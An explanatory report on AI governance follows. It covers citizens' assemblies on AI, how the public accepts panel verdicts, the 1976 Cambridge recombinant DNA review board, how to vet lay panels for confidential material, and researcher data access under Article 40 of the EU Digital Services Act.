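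That change is hard to interpret. Four days of learning may have calmed some unfounded fears. But the members' main teacher, Marcel Salathé, belonged to the AI centre that organised and helped to pay for the event. One of the proposals is for lasting government funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example of where the money could go. This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Before the assembly began, 57% of the region's residents who answered the questionnaire already had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Still, few people would have taken the result at face value if a technology company had hosted the event and the members had then recommended support for that company.

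In February 2026 the centre described the proposals as a basis for further reflection and reported no official response to them.

A control group can help separate the effect of taking part in a deliberation from the effect of outside news. If bad news about AI breaks during the same weeks, opinions should shift among both participants and controls, and the difference between the shifts shows the effect of taking part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups in October 2025 in a Deliberative Poll, a format that surveys people before and after they deliberate and does not require them to agree. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. The control groups can't show whether the briefing was slanted, because only the participants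 received it. The Colorado group was also small. In a random sample of 52, chance alone can shift a percentage by about 14 points in either direction.

The participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The legislature has since replaced that part of the law with *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the governor convened a work group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies, which negotiated while the federal government was attacking such state laws and a lawsuit was challenging Colorado's. The firm's list of the group's members includes nobody chosen by lot. If the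 citizens' deliberation influenced the new law at all, it did so informally.

The three panels considered AI in general, or a law about it. None of them had to decide whether a particular company's evidence supported its claims, and they worked from public information. They show that ordinary people can produce sensible, specific views on AI policy within a few days, but they are only indirect evidence about how a panel would cope with a developer's safety case. (AI companies have sponsored deliberations too, which raises the separate problem of who pays.)

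### Do other people accept the verdict?

Nearly everyone affected by a panel's judgement will have had no part in it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested how such people react. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether Ireland should introduce a basic income of €200 a week, then had them read an invented account of how the country decided. The decision always went against the reader's stated preference, because people who get their way tend to accept a decision however it was made. The accounts differed in whether a minipublic had given advice, whether the final decision followed that advice, and whether parliament or a referendum had the last word. Readers then rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

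| Change in the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A minipublic advises and the decision follows its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A minipublic advises and the decision goes against it | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| A referendum decides instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

When the decision followed the advice, fairness rose by 37% and acceptance by 22% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. These effects are useful but modest, and a referendum had larger ones. People with little trust in politicians accounted for most of the benefit.

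Because the decision went against every reader, a minipublic whose advice prevailed had also disagreed with the reader. So the largest gains from having a panel came from telling people that ordinary citizens had studied the question and decided against them. This is encouraging for a panel that has to give an unwelcome answer about a popular AI product.

The Irish readers did not think less of the process when politicians overruled the panel. However, *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, by van Dijk and Lefevere, describes a Belgian experiment with 3,102 people in which ignoring a panel reduced political support. Support rose when the government adopted all of a minipublic's recommendations, but when it adopted none, support fell below the level for an ordinary decision made without a panel. The results may differ because the Irish study measured views of one decision, while the Belgian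 one measured support for the political system more broadly. Either way, a government that expects to ignore a panel gains little by convening one and may lose support.

People also seem to care who the members are. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien find in *How minipublics can help democracy* that non-members support a minipublic and its conclusions when they see its members as "people like them". The finding is from a survey in Northern Ireland, and people who already like the idea of a minipublic may simply feel closer to its members. In *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public*, Pow reports an experiment there that varied how members were selected and who was eligible, and found no overall effect on perceived legitimacy. A better lottery algorithm therefore probably improves a panel's actual legitimacy more than its perceived legitimacy.

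In the Irish and Belgian studies, a public authority or voters had the final say. With an AI safety claim, the company often would, and people might react differently when a private firm overrules a panel of citizens.

### When governments pick and choose

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the usual cautionary example, and one of the Macron assemblies that Farrell and Han use to argue against the whole approach. Germann and colleagues cite a count by Courant which found that the government rejected 53% of the convention's recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving about a tenth intact. Germann and colleagues also cite Font and colleagues (2018) on the common worry that decision-makers adopt the recommendations that suit them and disregard the rest.

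A count like this treats every rejection as a failure, though some of the proposals may have been bad. Voters can also reject a panel's proposal, as they did in British Columbia when a panel proposed a new electoral system. Irish governments have not acted on a proposal for fixed-term parliaments, despite the success of the assemblies on marriage and abortion.

Still, some panels make it easier than others for a government to adopt only the proposals it likes. The Swiss assembly addressed about half of its proposals to society at large and the rest to policymakers. The government could pay for more research, leave out the tax on providers, and say truthfully that it had listened. This is much harder when a panel answers one question from a body that has promised in advance to reply with reasons.

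### Which questions to put to a panel

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for it, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions stayed within those limits. They are badly suited to working out why a system failed, which requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. Xiyue suggests that an assembly should set limits on official action before an emergency and leave the response to officials.

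This division works well for the GPT-6 Astra case. The panel's question would be something like this, which testing cannot answer: "About one forbidden request in twelve gets past the model's own refusals, and further filters stop most of those. Tighter filters would also block more of the people who defend hospitals. Should the company release the model to everyone, release it to selected defenders first, or wait?" The panel should not be asked whether OpenAI's hacking tests were sound, or whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Forty people could listen to two experts disagree about this and decide whom they found more convincing, as juries do, but they would be guessing at something a third expert with access could check.

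The wording of such a question involves choices. Somebody decided to mention hospitals and leave out the electricity grid, and "most of those" could mean 60% or 99%. A panel therefore needs to be able to send the question back, ask for other figures and call its own witnesses. It can also help before testing starts by saying which harms it most wants the testers to look for.

Time also limits what panels can judge. The Swiss organisers allowed several weeks for the questionnaire, held the assembly over two weekends and published the final report about three months later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about three months of GPT-6 Astra, so a panel that started work on release day could easily deliver its verdict after the company had replaced the model. This is a good reason to ask panels for standards that apply to a whole series of models. It also favours a standing body over a new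 one for each release. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent, properly funded assembly for the UK.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore makes a more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. She wants a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. The essay compares the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which all the hunters do best if they stay together to catch the stag, but each will chase a hare if they fear that the others are about to leave. The hunters need assurance, which in the AI race means a way to verify that rivals have slowed down and a witness whom every side believes.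 Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival.

They are right about that weakness, but an assembly would still depend on evaluators for its facts. It could judge what pace of development is too fast, but it could not detect whether a laboratory in California or Beijing had secretly sped up. Independence from governments would also be hard to achieve. The Swiss organisers got their random addresses from a government office, and a worldwide lottery would need a similar source in China. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a global assembly that meets in person and builds on national deliberations, but concedes there may not be enough time.

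*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes the most detailed of the 2026 proposals, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 people chosen by lot. The proposal covers only the United States. A constitution here is a developer's document setting out the values and rules it trains a model to follow. After a three-month briefing, members would serve for two years and choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The government would then buy only models trained on one of the three, though companies willing to give up federal contracts could ignore the Council.

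The proposal has two strengths. Choosing between finished documents is a judgement about values, which suits a panel, and it is more manageable than drafting one. Unlike the French convention, the proposal also ties the choice to government purchasing, so the choice has consequences even though the Council cannot command anyone.

Its main weakness is the briefing. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably play the central part in compiling and vetting them. The centre would also analyse the candidate constitutions and advise when to reconsider them. Members who learn most of what they know about AI from the industry and one agency may come to share their view of the choices. Giving civil-society groups and critics of the industry a share in writing the briefing would help.

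Recruitment would be difficult too. Only 177 of the 7,000 Swiss addresses, or 2.5%, produced a volunteer for four days. Far fewer people could commit to three months of study and a two-year term, and those who could would be less typical, unless the Council paid well and protected members' jobs.

The Council would also be judging documents. A constitution describes how a developer wants its model to behave, but the model can behave differently. Frazier would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test how models trained under each constitution perform, so the 100 members would have to rely on the Center's findings about whether the constitutions they had chosen were working.

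## Can a citizen panel be vetted and shown confidential material?

As of December 2026, no vetted citizen panel is known to have examined an AI developer's confidential safety evidence. The AI panels in Switzerland, Britain and the United States all worked from public information. The closest example so far is a trial jury. Swift (2026), in *US OpenAI jurors' AI concerns revealed*, reports that nine jurors dismissed Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. The claims concerned a charitable trust, so the jurors did not have to decide whether any model was safe. None of the handwritten questions they sent out was about the time limit that settled the case, which suggests that a panel's questions can differ a good deal from the issue it has to decide.

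The case for a vetted panel therefore rests on precedents from other fields. The best comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Supporters of this recombinant DNA research hoped for new medicines, while critics feared that a modified organism would escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ranked laboratories by how well they could contain such organisms, from P1 to P4. In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in a densely populated city.

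The city council held two crowded hearings that summer. In a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tells Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council then voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months and to set up a review board. It later extended the halt.

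The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. In the letter that set up the board, City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had turned down two other plans. One was to combine supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He told reporters it would be a "debating society" (Cramer, *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*). The other was a board of scientists. Sullivan objected that the dispute was among scientists, so he would struggle to find any who understood the subject and had not already taken a side. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He chose residents from different walks of life instead.

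Later accounts disagree about how many members there were. *A Controversy On Tape*, a recent history, gives nine. Cambridge Day (2026), a local news outlet, gives seven, but nothing from the time supports that number. Sullivan's letter lists nine members, and Cramer printed the same nine names. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the first chair, Francis Comunale, who was also the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Sullivan therefore appointed nine members but only eight voted, which explains why Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, called it an eight-person committee.

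The eight voters were:

- Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, who took over as chair
- Cornelia Wheeler, a former city councillor who had chaired its health committee
- William LeMessurier, a structural engineer
- John Brusch, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases
- Constance Hughes, a public health nurse and social worker
- Sister Mary Lucille Banach, secretary to the board of a Catholic hospital
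- Mary Nicoloro, a member of a neighbourhood committee and of a family charity's board
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped to run a policy programme at Tufts University

The board's eight members included two former councillors and an infectious-disease doctor, a mix that a lottery would have been unlikely to produce. Krimsky was also aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group that criticised the research, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). The board's record is therefore better evidence about carefully chosen residents than about typical ones.

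Sullivan allowed the board to hire scientific consultants, with his approval, and to request laboratory plans and reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. His letter contained no rule on secrecy. Park and Thacher report that he gave the members two months, but that they took more than four and heard 75 hours of testimony in open and closed sessions. According to Cambridge Day, they met twice a week. They questioned NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and critics. Scheffler describes the board as a kind of citizens' court that wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt", which no laboratory could literally have given.

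In December 1976 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Laboratories doing P3 work would have to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside the lab, train all their staff, test their organisms for antibiotic resistance, and try to detect any in workers' intestines. Each institution's biohazards committee would include technicians and at least one community member with no ties to the institution, and a new city committee would oversee all the work. The board also asked the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers, so that slow-developing illnesses would be noticed.

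Hayes told Dalton that the board's rule on weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. The board's own contribution was to decide how much caution the city should insist on, which is the sort of judgement that suits laypeople best.

The council first rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, as Dalton describes in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to adopt the board's recommendations in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance prohibited more hazardous experiments. A laboratory that broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close it.

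The prominent Harvard scientists George Wald and Matthew Meselson both praised the board's work. Meselson supported the research that the board had just approved, and complained only that the rule on bacteria was stricter than necessary. Wald still opposed the research. His praise is good evidence that the hearing was fair, because he was well informed and had lost the argument.

The new city committee soon toured Harvard's $600,000 DNA laboratory, as Chira (1978) describes in *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*. In 1982 a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from nearby drains and answered questions from city officials. The committee still exists, and 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge. Scheffler argues that local rules helped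 the industry by giving investors a stable environment, and counts ninety communities around Boston that had such rules by 2024. The companies probably came mainly for Harvard and MIT, but the rules did not drive them away.

The board had an easier job than a panel on AI would have, for three reasons. It needed little secret information. The council had already stopped the experiments, so the universities had a strong reason to cooperate. And the critics included biologists who understood the work as well as its supporters did. Park and Thacher thought that access to opposing experts was a major reason for the board's independence. They also regretted that the board was asked only about immediate health risks, and not about who would gain from genetic engineering. The Cambridge case is good evidence that laypeople can judge a technical dispute if they have several months and hear witnesses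 from both sides, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can keep a company's secrets.

### Other checks on lay members

Athens, which filled many public offices by lot, examined all its officials before they took up their posts, in a procedure called the *dokimasia*. *The Athenian Procedure(s) of dokimasia* studies its several forms. Phillips, in *Lysias 16*, gives the questions that Aristotle recorded in the *Athenian Constitution*. The examiner asked who the candidate's parents and grandfathers were, where the family tomb was, whether he treated his parents well and whether he had served on military campaigns. Witnesses confirmed the answers. The examiner then asked whether anyone wished to accuse the candidate, who could reply to any accusation.

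This was a check on the person, unrelated to access to secrets, so it set no rules on what he could later disclose. Asking everyone the same known questions was sensible, and so was the right of reply, but the open invitation to accusers also let personal enemies make accusations. Much of the surviving evidence comes from speeches in disputed cases, so it is hard to tell how often the procedure kept out the right people.

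American grand juries are the nearest precedent for secrecy. In the federal system, 16 to 23 citizens drawn at random hear a prosecutor's evidence in private and decide whether it justifies a criminal charge. They can see bank records and hear testimony that isn't public, and jurors who reveal what they heard can be punished for contempt of court. Jurors have long been only lightly vetted, which suggests that ordinary people can usually keep a secret when a court takes the duty seriously. Grand juries are less effective as a check on prosecutors. They normally hear only the prosecutor's side, and they nearly always approve the charges.

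Community members of biosafety committees handle experiment plans that the public may never see. Under Cambridge's 1977 ordinance, the city had to approve the community member on each institution's committee. The city's own committee could visit laboratories, review every research proposal and receive reports of violations from staff. The Cambridge Biosafety Committee (2017) still reviews permit applications, and City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) requires laboratories to report violations and accidents to it. The original ordinance did not forbid members from disclosing what they learned.

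Cambridge Day reports that recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere. The committees deserve only limited credit, because the research seems to have been less dangerous than critics feared. A single community member among a dozen specialists may also find it hard to press an objection.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed vetting system. Its patient representatives advise on how to design drug trials, which results matter and how much risk patients will accept for a benefit. *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026) reports that the first representative joined an FDA advisory committee in 1993 and that there are now more than 200. The FDA recruits them through open applications and patient groups, trains them, and pays their travel costs and lost wages. It vets them and makes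 them "special government employees", who work for the government temporarily while keeping their other jobs. They must then follow federal law on conflicts of interest and the law against revealing companies' trade secrets.

FDA staff said representatives had asked questions nobody else would have raised. But the conflict-of-interest rules have made it hard for patients to work with both the agency and drug companies, and companies have often already consulted the patients who know most about a disease. Representatives have also complained that they can't tell whether their advice changed anything. Lenhart wants a similar scheme for people affected by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a home. It would include people a lottery is likely to miss, such as the hospital patient in Lisbon. They would be harder to find than patients, though, because people usually know they are taking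 a drug but may not know that an AI system has affected them.

### Bagg's oversight jury

Somebody chose all of these people except the grand jurors and many of the Athenian officials. The strongest argument for using a lottery in this kind of work comes from the political scientist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. He proposes a citizen oversight jury that would meet for a few days or weeks to decide whether officials had favoured a private interest at the public's expense in a particular decision. Service would be compulsory, to avoid a jury of volunteers. Depending on the law that created it, the jury could overturn the decision or send it for further review.

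Bagg starts from the premise that a fair lottery is the only method of selection that nobody can influence. Companies can lobby the person who makes appointments, and money can influence elections. But a lottery also ignores good reasons for choosing someone, such as expertise. Bagg accepts this drawback where the danger of capture is greater.

He adds that capture often works through careers. An official who hopes for a job in an industry has a reason to go easy on it, whereas a juror will be back in an unrelated job within weeks. A company could still try bribes or threats, but the authorities can detect those more easily than an unspoken hope of employment. Officials also mix with the same people and tend to share the same blind spots, while members of a randomly chosen group are less likely to do so.

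The argument so far would support filling a whole parliament by lot. Bagg opposes this because he thinks people who write laws need long training, and whoever trains them gains power over them. A lottery therefore keeps its benefits only if members can learn the task in days. A jury can learn its task that quickly if it has one question to answer, a standard fixed in advance, and an openly partisan advocate on each side to explain the evidence.

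The jury would suit AI oversight best if it judged the examiners, for example by deciding whether a regulator had been too lenient with a developer. It could also decide whether a developer had met a published standard. But if the standard were "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", OpenAI's phrase about GPT-6 Astra, jurors would largely have to decide for themselves what it required.

Bagg argues, citing research on trial juries, that critics overstate the worry that ordinary people can't follow expert evidence. The Cambridge board's experience supports this, although that board had four months and his jury would have a few weeks at most. In that time, jurors could weigh two clear explanations of what a benchmark left out, but they shouldn't be expected to audit the benchmark themselves.

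A more serious problem is that jurors depend on staff to write the question, recruit the advocates and decide what evidence to admit. Bagg relies on the advocates to expose each other's tricks, which works in an ordinary dispute where both sides know the facts. If only the developer has seen its logs, the opposing advocate can't contradict it. A jury on AI would therefore need an opposing advocate with at least as much access as the jurors, and with technical staff to make use of it.

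Bagg himself worries most that another body with a veto will block useful reforms. A jury that could only stop releases might likewise keep a model from people who would benefit, so it should also be asked to consider what people would lose from a delay.

### How vetting distorts a sample

Vetting undermines Bagg's first premise, because whoever runs the checks can remove people selected by lottery. Even checks done in good faith can make a panel less representative.

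Suppose that half of a population is older and half is younger, and that the background check counts debts and frequent changes of address against a candidate. If 95% of the older people and 60% of the younger people pass, then out of every 200 people drawn, 95 older and 60 younger people remain. Older people now make up 61% of the pool, and a panel of 40 drawn from it would have about 24 or 25 older members.

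The organisers can correct the headcount by reserving 20 seats for each half, but all 20 younger members still come from the 60% who passed. Suppose 30% of younger people who pass distrust AI companies, compared with 70% of those who fail. Among all younger people, the figure is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70%, or 46%. A representative group of 20 would have about nine members who distrust the companies, but the vetted group would have about six. Giving younger people more seats wouldn't change that proportion.

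Quotas work only if the people in each group who pass vetting think much like those who fail. That may not be true of views on AI. A check that rejects anyone with an arrest record would exclude people arrested while protesting against a data centre, and a check on foreign ties would exclude many migrants, who may see surveillance differently from other residents.

Organisers could use an inexpensive survey to measure how much vetting skews the panel's views. Before the checks begin, they could ask everyone the lottery selects a few questions about AI. They could withhold the answers from the people doing the vetting, then publish the averages for those who passed and those who failed. A large gap would be a reason to relax the checks. If relaxing them were unsafe, the panel should at least hear witnesses who hold the missing views.

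### A workable design

The simplest way to limit the distortion is to show most members less confidential material. A panel deciding whether Astra's remaining risk was acceptable would need to know how often forbidden requests got through, what they could have led to, and whether any engineers had objected. It would not need working attack code, and no member would need the model's weights. Most of the 40 members could then serve with only a conflict-of-interest check and a legal duty of confidentiality. Three or four, chosen by a second lottery, could go through stricter checks and sit with the technical examiners who see the full record.

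A court office that already manages juries would be a good choice to vet the panel's members. The developer could object to a particular member and give its reasons, but a judge would decide. Neither the developer nor an agency whose work the panel might criticise should do the vetting. Park and Thacher warned that Cambridge's method depended on the outlook of the officials who happened to be in charge.

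The vetting office should publish the grounds for exclusion before the draw. Reasonable grounds include working for the developer or a rival, owning a substantial amount of their shares, having a close relative who does either, and a conviction for fraud or for leaking secrets. Small holdings through a pension fund should not count, or the checks would remove a large part of the middle class. Opinions about AI, union membership, foreign birth and peaceful protest should not count either. Sullivan wanted to exclude scientists with "preconceived views", but applying that rule to citizens would give the office far too much discretion.

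Anyone the office rejects should get the reason in writing and be able to appeal to a different judge within about a week. The organisers can draw substitutes in the meantime so that appeals do not delay the hearing. Athenians whom the Council rejected could also appeal to a court.

The panel should be free to publish its verdict, the vote, its reasons and any dissent, along with a list of everything it asked for and whether the developer supplied it. A security reviewer could remove only specified kinds of detail, such as attack instructions or users' conversations, and would have a short deadline to do so. Neither the reviewer nor the developer could change the conclusions. Members could talk about their own reasoning afterwards, and they would need a protected way to alert a regulator if they thought the developer was hiding a serious danger.

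People outside the panel would still have to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence for it. Members with stricter clearance could help by checking a random sample of the developer's cuts. If a tenth of the cuts were unjustified, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), though the technical examiners would still have to recognise it. The advocates on both sides could also say publicly whether they got a fair hearing, without revealing any evidence. Outsiders would learn most from the losing side's answer, as they did from Wald's in Cambridge.

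The developer should also deposit a sealed copy of the evidence with the court and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files. This can't prove that the developer handed over everything. But much of the material becomes safe to release once the developer or others have fixed the flaws it describes, and anyone could then compare it with the panel's reasons.

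## How does accredited researcher access work under European platform law?

Researchers who want a large online company's internal data have usually had to ask the company. In the European Union, they can now ask a regulator instead. The regulator decides whether they qualify and, if they do, tells the company to provide the data. The company can't refuse just because it would prefer to keep the data private. This right comes from Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), and from January 2027 it will apply to at least part of ChatGPT.

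The DSA puts its strictest duties on very large services, which are platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. There are about 25 of them. Each must assess the "systemic risks" that its design or use creates in the EU, and take steps to reduce them. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) summarises these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental well-being. The companies write the assessments themselves, and Article 40 gives outsiders a way to compare them with the underlying data.

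### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40, which has applied since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as posts, view counts and product listings. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give them access without undue delay and, where technically possible, in real time. They need this right even though the data is public, because a study of an election may need millions of posts, and collecting that many requires automated access. In October 2025, for example, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies algorithms, and two partners asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in EU countries.

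Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act covers data that the public can't see. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, approves "vetted researchers" and requests the data from the platform on their behalf. The researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or to check whether the platform's measures against those risks work. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, expects applicants to consider first whether public data would be enough.

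The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its preamble gives examples of data researchers can request: what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, and records of moderated content and of changes to the moderation systems. It also lists data from pre-release tests of new features, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different groups of users. The list does not include AI model weights, although the Commission describes the entries as current examples that may change.

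Paragraph 4 was supposed to apply from 17 February 2024. AlgorithmWatch submitted a request that day about the use of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections, but the procedure did not start working until 20 months later, long after the elections.

### Who qualifies

A vetted researcher must belong to a research organisation, which the DSA defines by reference to the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The definition covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. The body must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with decisive influence over the body must not get preferential access to its research results.

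Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, explain why they need it, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

Non-profit civil-society groups can qualify, because the DSA's preamble extends the definition of a research organisation to those that carry out scientific research in support of a public-interest mission. This helps a group like AlgorithmWatch, but not one that only campaigns.

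The law has no separate category for journalists. A newspaper's main purpose is not scientific research, and most newspapers are businesses, so a reporter who wants non-public data would normally have to join a team at a university or research institute. Paragraph 12 does not require an affiliation, but a reporter would still need to be independent of commercial interests and use the data for research on systemic risks. A newsroom that sells its stories might have difficulty meeting the independence condition.

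Researchers outside the EU can apply for both kinds of data. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, the research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can be based anywhere. A team in Nairobi could therefore ask for data on how ChatGPT affects German voters. It could not use Article 40 to investigate the pay of local workers who labelled the model's training data, because that isn't a risk in the EU. If personal data would leave the EU, the coordinator must also consider the rules on international transfers, which can delay its decision.

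### From application to access

An application begins with the company's data catalogue, a public description of the data it holds. The company also suggests how researchers might access each kind of data. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may request data that it doesn't list, but in practice they often have to guess what exists. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, who found the catalogues superficial so far.

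The researchers then open an account on an EU portal and apply either to the coordinator in their own country or to the "coordinator of establishment", the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains that a home coordinator only passes on the application with an initial assessment, and that the coordinator of establishment decides. For most very large services, that coordinator is Coimisiún na Meán.

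If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request". This sets the dates when access must begin and end, and how the researchers will get the data. The company might send them a copy, for example, or let them analyse the data in a secure system without removing any of it. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request, so anyone can see what the researchers asked for.

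The company can ask for an amendment only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, such as different data that would still answer the research question. The coordinator then considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already prevent it. Under the Commission's rules, commercial concerns can justify stricter safeguards but not an automatic refusal.

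A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. The company can also go to court. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, notes that the deadlines for an appeal are tight.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
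|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator of establishment | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for an amendment | Company | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator of establishment | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Company | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and start | Company and coordinator | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Company and coordinator | 40 working days |

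If the company uses every step and the coordinator agrees to mediate, these time limits add up to nearly eight months, even without a court case. At its recent pace, OpenAI could replace a model twice in that time.

Once access begins, the company must also provide the documents that researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. It can restrict their use of standard analytical tools, or set rules on storing and deleting data, only if the reasoned request contains those limits. The coordinator can withdraw access from researchers who stop meeting the conditions, but must hear their side first.

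### A rejected request for TikTok data

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The subjects included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September Bruns noted that the coordinators still hadn't approved any application under paragraph 4. Nobody seems to have reported an approval since.

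In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe in detail how their team was refused access to data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not reliably supply, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and moderators' internal guidelines. The Commission had already opened an investigation of TikTok over election risks, so the team had good reason to think the subject qualified.

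They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026, almost exactly 80 working days later. It found that they had failed five of the seven conditions:

- They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
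- They had not adequately justified the data and the period they asked for.
- They had not explained clearly enough what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

The most surprising result was that the researchers failed to prove their status, since they worked full time at universities. They had sent documents in a language that was not official in Ireland. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to govern the application, but the Dutch coordinator gave only a non-binding opinion, and Irish law governed the decision.

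Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the coordinators had published much guidance, and they treated the application like a bid for a research grant. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They also defend strict safeguards, because the data can reveal a society's weaknesses as well as private information about its members. Loose safeguards would be hard to defend after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a researcher passed Facebook data to political consultants.

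Even so, the case is worrying, because two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work and still misunderstood what the coordinator required. A small non-profit with no legal department would probably do worse. Some of the problems are easy to fix. The coordinators could publish a model application and give applicants a week or two to supply a missing translation without losing their place in the queue.

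Academics usually want data so that they can publish papers, which other academics check partly by examining the data. Vetted researchers may be unable to share their data outside their team, so Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. Without them, the people best able to use the right of access may prefer easier projects, and readers will have to trust findings that few others can check.

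### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

In the first week of the new procedure, AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests about AI. It concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes and places above the ordinary search results. The group's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that people who read a summary may never visit the sites it draws on, and that newspapers could lose the traffic that pays for their reporting. AlgorithmWatch asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the overview and stay on Google.

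Outsiders can't answer this question from search results, since only Google knows what its users clicked. It also illustrates a systemic risk well, because the DSA specifically protects media pluralism.

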